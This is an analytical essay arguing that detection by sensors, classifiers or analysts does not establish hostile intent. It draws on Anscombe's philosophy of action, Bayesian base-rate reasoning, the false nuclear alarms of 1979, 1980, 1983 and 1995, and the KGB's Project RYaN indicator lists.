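# Why Detecting an Object or a Movement Does Not Establish Hostile Intent

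## What a detection shows and what a claim of intent adds

Automated detection uses sensors and software to find objects, identify them and track their movements. Armed forces use it to watch for missiles and aircraft, schools use it to look for weapons, and intelligence agencies use it to pick out people whose movements resemble those of known militants. The systems differ widely in design, but they all detect what is present and what it is doing. The people who rely on them usually also want to know whether anybody means harm, and they often treat the detection itself as the answer.

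Inferring hostile intent from a detection requires evidence that the detector does not supply. The problem predates machine learning, and soldiers have made the same error using only their own eyes. In Afghanistan, according to Gaston (2017), soldiers killed civilians who came too close to a checkpoint, ran away from approaching troops or tended their irrigation ditches, because the soldiers assumed that such behaviour meant an imminent threat. The soldiers were right that the farmers were in the ditches but wrong about why they were there.

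### Five claims and the evidence each one needs

A US Army lawyer gave a similar example in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a study of how American troops judged hostile intent in Iraq and Afghanistan. A man is digging in the middle of the night. Troops on the ground might recognise that he is working on an irrigation ditch, but someone in a helicopter might jump to a different conclusion. Suppose also that the helicopter carries an infrared camera, software analyses the pictures, and the man is beside a road. An observer could then make five separate claims about him.

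| Claim | The man by the road | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: something is there | A warm shape on the verge | A signal stronger than empty ground produces |
| Identification: it is of this kind | A person with a spade | Features that separate spades from look-alikes, rifles included |
| Activity: it is doing this | He is digging | A run of images long enough to rule out other movements |
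| Intent: its goal is this | He wants to put something under the road | Evidence of what he knows and wants, set against other reasons to dig |
| Hostile intent: the goal is harm | He wants to kill whoever drives past | Evidence that the buried thing is a weapon, that he knows it, and that he wants its effect |

A sharper camera or a foot patrol can settle detection, identification and activity by showing whether the shape is a man and whether he is digging. But even a perfect film of the digging would not show his goal. Useful evidence of that includes who sent him, what he did that afternoon, and what other people in the district do at that hour. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* notes that road crews in some countries work at night because it is cooler. Their work can also involve burying things under the road.

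Even a correct claim about someone's goal may not establish whether they will cause harm. Soldiers told the Harvard clinic about a driver who did not slow down at a checkpoint because he was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An observer who concluded that he wanted to get through without stopping would have been right, but still would not have known whether he was dangerous.

Designers can build a claim of intent into the software before anyone looks at a screen. The Just Security essay describes a hypothetical rule that marks any object flying towards the user at more than 300 knots as a potential incoming threat. The rule uses only speed and heading, but "threat" is a conclusion about what the object will do next. Airliners often fly faster than 300 knots, sometimes towards military bases. A machine-learning system can learn the same rule without anyone writing it down, if enough of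 the training examples that people labelled "incoming threat" were fast and inbound.

### One movement, several descriptions

In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) gave the classic account of why an activity does not determine its goal. A single action has many true descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, cutting up Smith's plank and making a squeaky noise, and he can know what he is doing under one description but not under another.

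Anscombe's best-known example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints, is a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house. He knows that somebody has poisoned the source and that the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous state. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household, and he is also clicking out a rhythm and casting an odd shadow on a rockery. Anscombe would ask him why he is doing each of these things to find out which are intentional. If he answers that he did not know he was casting a shadow, he was not casting it intentionally. The descriptions under which his action is intentional form an order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains with the word "because": he moves his arm because he is operating the pump, and he operates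 the pump because he is sending water to the house.

In Anscombe's next version of the example, the man makes the same movements and still knows that the water is poisonous, but he says that he did not care about that and was only doing his job. We can add a third man who does not know about the poison. A film of the three would show the same arm movement on the same pump, though only one of them is pumping in order to kill. Anscombe also asks whether a person can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. The same doubt applies to confessions and denials when investigators use them as ground truth (the independently established fact against which they check a system's output).

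Anscombe went further and argued that calling an action intentional does not attribute to it an extra feature that it has at the time. If she was right, there is no such feature for a better camera to find. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, finds that her argument works against the view that intentions are intrinsic physical properties of the agent, but not against the view, now held by many philosophers, that an intention is a brain state with the right connections to the rest of the mind and the world. This dispute matters less for surveillance than for philosophy, since a camera does not record brain states either.

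Intentions can still be known, and Anscombe thought so too. She wanted the study of intention to begin with "what a man actually does" rather than with the hidden contents of his mind, and she noted that a plain description of someone's actions will often state what he intends. An onlooker who reports that the man means to pump water is almost certainly right. The onlooker is more likely to be wrong further along the chain of "becauses", where the description depends on facts outside the movement, such as the poison, and on whether the man knows them.

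Her account also suggests that better evidence of intent would come from what people do when they learn that their actions will not achieve the supposed goal. A man cannot claim to be digging in order to water his field if he accepts that the digging will bring no water. A single image cannot show how people respond to learning that their actions will fail.

### Capability, hostile act and hostile intent

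Soldiers need a working version of these distinctions because they may have to decide within seconds. American forces take theirs from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a 2005 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out. Under the rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property under their protection. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of these. Both terms also cover actual or threatened force that would obstruct the forces' mission. Witnesses can report a hostile act because it has already happened, but a finding of hostile intent is always partly a forecast.

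The released text does not define capability (what someone is able to do). It includes "technological capabilities" among the information a commander weighs, together with intelligence and political and military factors, when judging whether hostile intent exists. One partly censored line reads that missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent when", and the conditions that followed are removed. Those conditions would be unnecessary if the ability to fire a missile were enough to establish hostile intent. The rules also state, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent."

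National leaders face the same gap between detection and intent on a larger scale. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. Whether there were nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba was a smaller question, and counting them could not show how far the Soviets would go.

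The American definition depends mainly on the word "imminent", which the rules explain mostly by adding that it does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic considers the definition too vague and too broad, and attributes some of the civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan to it. The criticism seems fair, because a soldier who must forecast an attack without being told how far ahead to look will tend to rely on whatever he can see.

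Identification alone permits force in one situation, when the proper authority has declared a group hostile. American units may then attack its members without observing any hostile act or intent, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US military handbook of operational law, describes this as a change in the basis for engagement, which "shifts from conduct to status". Units no longer need to establish what a given person means to do, and the declaration itself does not establish it.

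### What a confidence score refers to

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. A typical one computes a number for every label on a fixed list, then rescales the numbers so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1. The confidence score reported with a detection is the number for the highest-scoring label. A score of 0.99 for "rifle" therefore means that "rifle" fits the picture far better than the other labels on the list, according to the patterns in the training data. The score does not measure danger, though it is easy to mistake for such a measure. If "umbrella" is not on the list, the program cannot assign it. If the training pictures included no children with sticks, a possibility that the Just Security essay raises, a high score for "gun" on such a child means very little.

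A classifier's score can be read as a probability only after someone has checked its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated thing turns out to be true. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 pictures that it scores 0.99 for "rifle" contain a rifle, provided that the pictures resemble those used in the check. The score covers only the presence of a rifle, because the people who labelled the training pictures marked objects and did not record what anyone went on to do with them. Classifiers sometimes misidentify objects, as in the school gun alarm in Baltimore County, but a correct label would leave the holder's intent just as uncertain.

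A short calculation shows how little the score can contribute. Take the simplest case, in which an image bears on intent only through the object it shows. Once an observer knows whether the person has a gun, in other words, the picture holds no further clue. Then:

P(hostile | image) = P(hostile | object) × P(object | image) + P(hostile | no object) × P(no object | image)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula takes the chance of hostility with the object and the chance without it, and weights each by how likely that situation is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the people who carry a gun at a certain place mean harm, that 1 in 10,000 of those without a gun do, and that a calibrated detector gives 0.99 for "gun":

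0.02 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0198 + 0.000001 = 0.019801

The chance that the person is hostile is about 2%. A perfect detector would raise the 0.99 to 1 and lower the 0.01 to 0, making the chance exactly 2%. That differs from the excellent detector's result by only 0.02 percentage points. Even a mediocre detector, with a score of 0.80, would give 1.6%.

The probability of hostile intent is a weighted average of 0.02 for a person with a gun and 0.0001 for a person without one, so no detector score can raise it above 0.02. That limit depends on the place and the people in it. It will be low in a district where farmers carry guns to protect their livestock and much higher on a front line, and a detector trained only to recognize guns provides no information about either place. A detection is still a good reason to look again, because on these figures a person with a gun is 200 times as likely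 to be hostile as a person without one. Whether it justifies doing more depends on how much harm could come from acting wrongly or from failing to act.

A picture may show a person with a rifle at the shoulder, pointed at a crowd. That posture is evidence of intent, but the analyst still needs to know how strong the evidence is, and the detector's score for "rifle" does not measure this.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

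Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the way to weigh a posture, a speed or a heading. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

P(hostile | sign) / P(harmless | sign) = [P(hostile) / P(harmless)] × [P(sign | hostile) / P(sign | harmless)]

The first bracket is the odds of hostile intent before anyone has seen the sign. These odds come from the base rate, the share of hostile cases among all the cases a system encounters. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if intent is hostile divided by its probability if intent is not hostile.

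In a hypothetical example, a radar network follows a million tracks, each the path of one moving object, and 10 of them are hostile. Analysts have found a sign, such as a direct course towards a naval base, that appears in 90% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones.

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

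The network raises roughly 10,009 alarms, of which 9 are true, so an operator who treats an alarm as an attack will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99,999 by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives the same result, about 1 to 1,111. The sign is good by ordinary standards, but hostile tracks are so rare that nearly all alarms are false. If one track in ten were hostile, the same sign would yield odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. A buyer who learns only that a system catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else cannot tell which of these situations he is in.

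Now suppose that the approach to a civilian airport runs past the base, so that 90% of harmless tracks head towards the base as well. The likelihood ratio is then 1. The network flags 9 hostile tracks and 899,991 harmless ones, and 9 in 900,000 is the same proportion as 10 in a million, so knowing that a track heads towards the base does not change the probability that it is hostile. This is an identifiability problem, so measuring the course more precisely, or taking more measurements of the same kind, would not help.

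In practice, observers often underestimate the bottom half of the ratio, which is how many harmless people show an alarming sign. Under the Standing Rules of Engagement, American forces should consider, before they fire at an aircraft, that it may be civilian, in distress or carrying a defector, or that its crew may be lost. Any of these could explain why an aircraft with no hostile purpose is flying an alarming course. Soldiers told the Harvard clinic about drivers at checkpoints who failed to slow down or heed a warning because of bad brakes, a loud radio, a mobile phone or a missing pair of glasses. One officer recalled that nine times out of ten, a vehicle that came too close had a driver who was not paying attention. That recollection is not a count, but it would mean that at most one in ten of these drivers was hostile.

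American troops try to get better evidence before they shoot. In one version of the drill, they shout or signal, use a dazzling light, show their weapons, and then take a last look. By the logic of the likelihood ratio, if harmless drivers obeyed a warning and attackers ignored it, ignoring it would be evidence of hostile intent. An Army lawyer told the clinic that if the car keeps speeding after a warning shot, the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose, so the soldiers can presume he has bad intentions. That presumption fails if the driver never heard the shot or never knew the rules. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted at least 205 civilian deaths in incidents of this type from 2008 to 2013, caused by both Afghan and international forces.

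Behaviour can still be strong evidence of intent, provided that somebody knows the likelihood ratio and that it is far from 1. If 90% of hostile tracks showed a certain sign and only 9 harmless tracks in a million did, the radar network would raise 9 true alarms and 9 false ones, and an operator would have good reason to take each of them seriously. Weaker signs can also add up. When signs are independent both among hostile tracks and among harmless ones, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three signs with ratios of 90 each would raise the chance of hostility from 1 in 100,000 to about 88%. Real signs are seldom independent. For example, a course towards the base and a shrinking distance from it are nearly the same fact, so an analyst who counts both is counting the same evidence twice.

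The ratio is hard to measure mainly because we need to know how often hostile cases produce the sign. Attacks are rare, and attackers who learn what the watchers look for can stop doing it. Harmless cases are plentiful, so a month of ordinary traffic will show how often they produce the sign, and that rate alone sets an upper limit on the ratio. A sign that appears in 1% of harmless cases cannot multiply the odds of hostility by more than 100, because it cannot appear in more than 100% of hostile cases. If 10 tracks in a million are hostile, at best about one alarm in a thousand will be true.

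## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1995

No country has ever suffered an attack by nuclear missiles, so every warning of one has been false. Officers still have to take such warnings seriously. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 occasions in 1979 when duty officers conferred about a signal that might mean a threat to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Bayes' rule implies that people should doubt even a very good alarm when an attack is so unlikely. The officers had little time to weigh this, because a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

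Four alarms between 1979 and 1995 became famous. In 1979 and 1980 American computers produced warnings although the sensors had detected nothing. In 1983 a Soviet computer misidentified sunlight as the flames of American rockets. In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, and the people watching it had to work out its purpose.

### Checking one sensor against another

American forces looked for missiles in two ways. Satellites detected the infrared light of the burning motor, and some minutes later radars on the ground detected the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater call this use of two methods a critical feature of the system's design. It is useful because the methods go wrong for different reasons. In 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, but the moon does not produce the infrared signal of a rocket motor.

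Suppose that two sensors each give a false alarm on one night in a thousand, and that their errors are independent. Both will give one on the same night about once in a million nights, or once in 2,700 years. But if both send their data through one computer that fails on one night in a thousand, their errors are no longer independent, and the combined system can give false alarms as often as the computer fails.

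A second sensor can confirm that somebody has launched a missile, but not why. Odom (1980) describes an example in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant. American sensors had detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, meaning the range of places where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The launches were real, and the Soviet forces were training. Extra sensors would have confirmed the launches without showing their purpose. Sensors could also have tracked the missile until its landing point became clear, but if it had been heading for Oregon, waiting would have used up the time for a response.

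### 1979 and 1980: warnings without a detection

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters for missile warning, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

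The sensors had detected no missiles. NORAD staff had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

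Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that several command centres showed the attack at once, so it did not look like a local fault. But the screens were all repeating one error from one source, so their agreement was not further evidence of an attack. In response to the warning, missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him aboard.

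Officers found the mistake by checking the sensors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that officers looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Wright adds that the radar sites reported no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way. A headline on the Archive's 2020 posting says instead that after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway". The Foundation's version is more likely, because NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, and nobody convened the final type of conference, which would have brought in the president.

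A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the next alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles too. Within minutes the command posts decided that the data were wrong, because the direct lines from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers.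 They would not have had the last reason if the faulty chip that caused the alarm had sent them all the same false numbers.

Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

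Both the test software and the line check had imitated a real attack so closely that a single fault could turn either into a warning. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. It also built a separate site for testing software. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expected this site to prevent another error like that of November 1979. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

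### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches.

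It is unclear which false alarm prompted the call. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the call. The number 2,200 also fits June better, since a chip that turns zeros into twos could produce it, though not 250.

Odom's own notes make the story harder to accept as told. The 2020 posting quotes him on the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he did after the Kuril launches, he was describing the call to a man he had supposedly telephoned three times during it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an earlier call, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon rang Odom about a reported missile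 launch off the coast of Oregon and he wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he had left. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several of these nights into one. Brzezinski may well have had such a call, but the story is weak evidence of how close Carter came to having to decide.

### 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from new satellites. Soviet leaders were worried about Able Archer, a NATO exercise planned for that autumn. A computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

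The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle, near the edge of the Earth. At that angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. Forden and colleagues worked out that on that night the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in a line. They think high clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, reflected sunlight toward the satellite. If so, the sensor detected real light and the computer misidentified it as a missile. A Soviet commission reportedly came to a similar conclusion, that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

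Petrov's crew tested the equipment and found nothing wrong, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. But the operators could see no launch in the satellite picture, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

RFE/RL adds that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, even minutes later. But the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only about 15, so real missiles would have stayed below the radar horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes. During that time, the radar screens would have been expected to be empty whether or not there was an attack.

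Petrov made the right judgement under great pressure, but he was not the only person who could have stopped a war. The popular claim that he saved the world assumes that the Soviet Union was prepared to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Soviet forces planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Podvig thinks that the alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, that such alarms arrived there with some regularity, and that its officers would probably have recognised this one as false without Petrov. At most, the leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

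### 1995: a real rocket over Norway

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it and measured its height and speed correctly. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than the ones scientists usually launched from there, and on radar it resembled a Trident, an American nuclear missile carried by submarines.

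Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket resembled a Trident missile on radar. Its first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon and then coasted into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails behind the missile. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident firing its second stage and shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed.

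The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it was also crossing the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radar just before a larger attack. The rocket's direction was therefore consistent with both a harmless launch and the start of a nuclear war.

This theory could be tested with other sensors. Blinding the radar would make sense only if more missiles were coming, and Russian satellites, which could see the American missile fields, showed no launches. This was evidence about purpose only because somebody had first worked out what the supposed attacker would have to do next. It was also incomplete, because the satellites did not cover the oceans where other Tridents might be. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, satellites helped to settle three of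 these four false alarms by showing no massive attack, but caused the other one.

The most useful evidence was Norway's advance notice of the launch, which Podvig thinks probably never reached the radar operators. They would have learned from it who was launching the rocket and why, which a better radar could not have shown them.

Accounts differ on how close Russia came to a launch. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for talking to military leaders and authorising the preliminary command. *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects several accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", and the arms-control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's officers were believed to have told him he had to launch.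 Podvig rated the danger "3 out of 10". He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later.

Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate the alarm. A Russian journalist suggested at the time that the Kremlin wanted to remind the West of its nuclear weapons while its army was doing badly in Chechnya. The officers who ran the warning system were also trying to keep the missile forces from taking it over. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase in earnest, Podvig knows of no account in which anyone issued the preliminary command. There is poor evidence that Russia nearly launched its missiles, although the alarm was real.

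### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov disbelieved the computer partly because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. His argument about the number of missiles used a belief about what the enemy would intend to discount a detection, whereas people usually infer the enemy's intent from a detection.

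This can be sound reasoning. If an American attack would almost certainly involve hundreds of missiles, a report of five is much less likely during an attack than during a malfunction, so it is evidence against an attack. But the argument assumes that Petrov was right about American plans and that the satellites would have detected most of the missiles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judges that the system could probably detect a massive attack, which supports the second assumption. In September 1983, however, the system had been in service for less than a year.

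The other alarms show how Petrov's rule could fail. In November 1979 the display showed a massive attack, as he would have expected of a real one, so the rule would have given officers no reason to doubt it. In 1995 there was only one rocket. Officers following the rule would have correctly dismissed it, but they would also have dismissed a single Trident sent to blind the radar. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers ignored small launches would have had good reason to begin an attack with one.

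The rule could also fail if the United States launched five missiles by accident. Petrov would have dismissed a real launch, even though he was right that nobody was starting a war. His mistake might not have caused a war, since Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have treated a single launch as an accident and held their fire, but the people in the missiles' path would have lost their warning. The absence of a launch in the satellite picture was better evidence because it did not depend on any theory about American plans.

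### Sagan on "human safeguards"

After the alarms of June 1980, the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, warned Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But he assured him that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater were also reassured, and wrote that the people in the system had correctly evaluated the machines' errors. But the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

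In *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan criticised officials' confidence in the command system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Sagan also thought that officials had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, and that they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that parts of it were badly designed.

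The documents give him some support. NORAD had known that testing software on its live warning computer, the 427M, was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. A memo from Brzezinski's files, which the Office of the Historian has published, objects to a proposed study of the warning system: "There may be some good reasons for a study, but they escape me."

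A good record also cannot prove Brown's claim of "no chance." American officers evaluated 147 possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980 without a disaster. If each evaluation had carried an independent 1% risk of a disastrous mistake, they would still have had a 23% chance of avoiding such a mistake in all 147.

Brown was right that people stopped these errors, but they needed something to check the warnings against. The officers of June 1980 had direct lines from the sensors, and Petrov's crew had a picture. Someone with only the final display would have had to rely on guesses about the enemy. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers but questioned whether officers so good at recognising bad data could have dealt with a real attack that followed bad data.

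## Project RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a planned attack

A satellite or radar can detect a missile only after launch. From 1981 the Soviet Union also tried to detect an American attack days before launch, by looking for signs that the American government had decided on one. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called this effort RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

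In a speech announcing the new task in the spring of 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" (National Security Archive, 2018). The Archive notes that there was no evidence of any NATO plan to attack. An officer told only not to miss an attack has little reason to worry about false alarms.

### The tasks of February 1983

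On 17 February 1983, KGB headquarters sent a standing order to its stations in NATO countries. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, reprints the passage explaining why the order was urgent. Soviet leaders would have roughly 20 minutes to react to missiles launched from the United States, but headquarters calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to put in West Germany would arrive in four to six minutes. Headquarters therefore wanted to learn of the decision to attack, which it expected to come seven to ten days before the strike.

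Headquarters reasoned that even a secret decision to attack would lead to observable consultations and preparations. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of East German intelligence files with commentary, reports that headquarters set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where leaders would shelter and how much blood the blood banks held. They were also to watch nuclear decision-makers, weapons stores, lines of communication, and the heads of churches and banks.

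The National Security Archive considers many of these signs very poor, but thinks that watching missile depots, decision-makers and communications might have shown whether an attack was coming. That seems right, because a government could prepare a surprise attack without involving the blood banks but could not launch missiles without giving orders.

The KGB relied on such signs because it had no agents who could report a decision to attack. Fischer, in his comments for Schaefer and colleagues, adds that some of the signs came from assuming the enemy would prepare for war as the Soviet Union and its allies would. Officers therefore looked for stockpiles of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle.

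Soviet and East German agents had good access to NATO headquarters, where they learned how the alliance planned to detect a Soviet attack in time to defend itself. The KGB argued that the same "crisis management" system could also support an attack. This was true, so the system's existence was not evidence of either purpose.

### The catalogue of 292 indicators

By October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators. In November 1984 it produced a catalogue listing 292 of them in five groups: political, military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to watch the White House car park, for example, and to note how the US National Archives treated its most important documents. Jones finds the full catalogue more rational than earlier excerpts had suggested. The KGB had correctly identified two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear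 war, and was watching them.

In July 1984 the head of the KGB set up a division with 300 posts to run the project, and 50 officers were soon monitoring the indicators around the clock. But the KGB and its East German partners do not appear to have ranked or weighted the indicators, and Schaefer and colleagues found no rule for how many of them would mean that an attack was coming.

With a list this long, some signs will almost always be present. Suppose that in peacetime each of the 292 indicators appears in only one fortnight in a hundred. Officers would see about three of them in an average fortnight, so three signs would be no cause for alarm. If the indicators were independent, at least one would appear in about 95% of fortnights.

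### The VRYAN model

The KGB also had a computer model called VRYAN, in which the V stands for the Russian word for "surprise". The best account of it is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House and the US government declassified in 2015. The Board got many of its details only from intelligence reports, and censors have removed the sources' names.

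According to these reports, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

The model combined all this into a score for Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also reported a claim that the Soviet Union would then strike first within a few weeks, but it found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military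 plans. It did not know how far the monthly reports influenced the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country.

The score measured capability, but KGB analysts used it to infer intent. They assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. Since American power was fixed at 100, a few bad years for the Soviet economy could lower the score and so indicate a greater danger of attack, even if American capabilities and intentions had not changed.

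The premise had some logic, because a stronger country risks less by attacking. But superiority has other uses, and Andropov described one in July 1981 to Erich Mielke, the East German minister of state security. He said the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted superiority so they could "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without fighting. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. The score would have been the same whether the United States wanted to bully the Soviet Union or destroy it. The United States had also been the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and had not used them against the Soviet Union, which was another reason to doubt that superiority would lead to an attack.

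The Advisory Board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A number that falls from month to month looks like a measurement of danger, even when the danger is only assumed.

### Reports that officers did not believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, revealed the project to the West. He called it "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

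In the Advisory Board's account of the London residency, none of the political officers assigned to the project believed an attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the residency was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. In March 1984 the chief had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it arrived in Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The residency also reported a local campaign for blood donors, since blood drives were on the list of signs to watch for, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

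KGB officers customarily left specific sources out of such reports, so a reader in Moscow could not tell when a cable repeated a newspaper story. The reader would naturally assume that an experienced officer had thought the news important, when the officer had sent it because it matched the list. If officers forward every match whatever they think of it, they will send much the same reports whether or not anyone is planning an attack, and the likelihood ratio of a report will be close to 1.

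The KGB required residencies to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, which it had never done before. This rule could have helped, because a long record of such reports would have shown how often the signs appeared in peacetime. But the London officers often failed to send them, and headquarters praised the report about blood donors instead.

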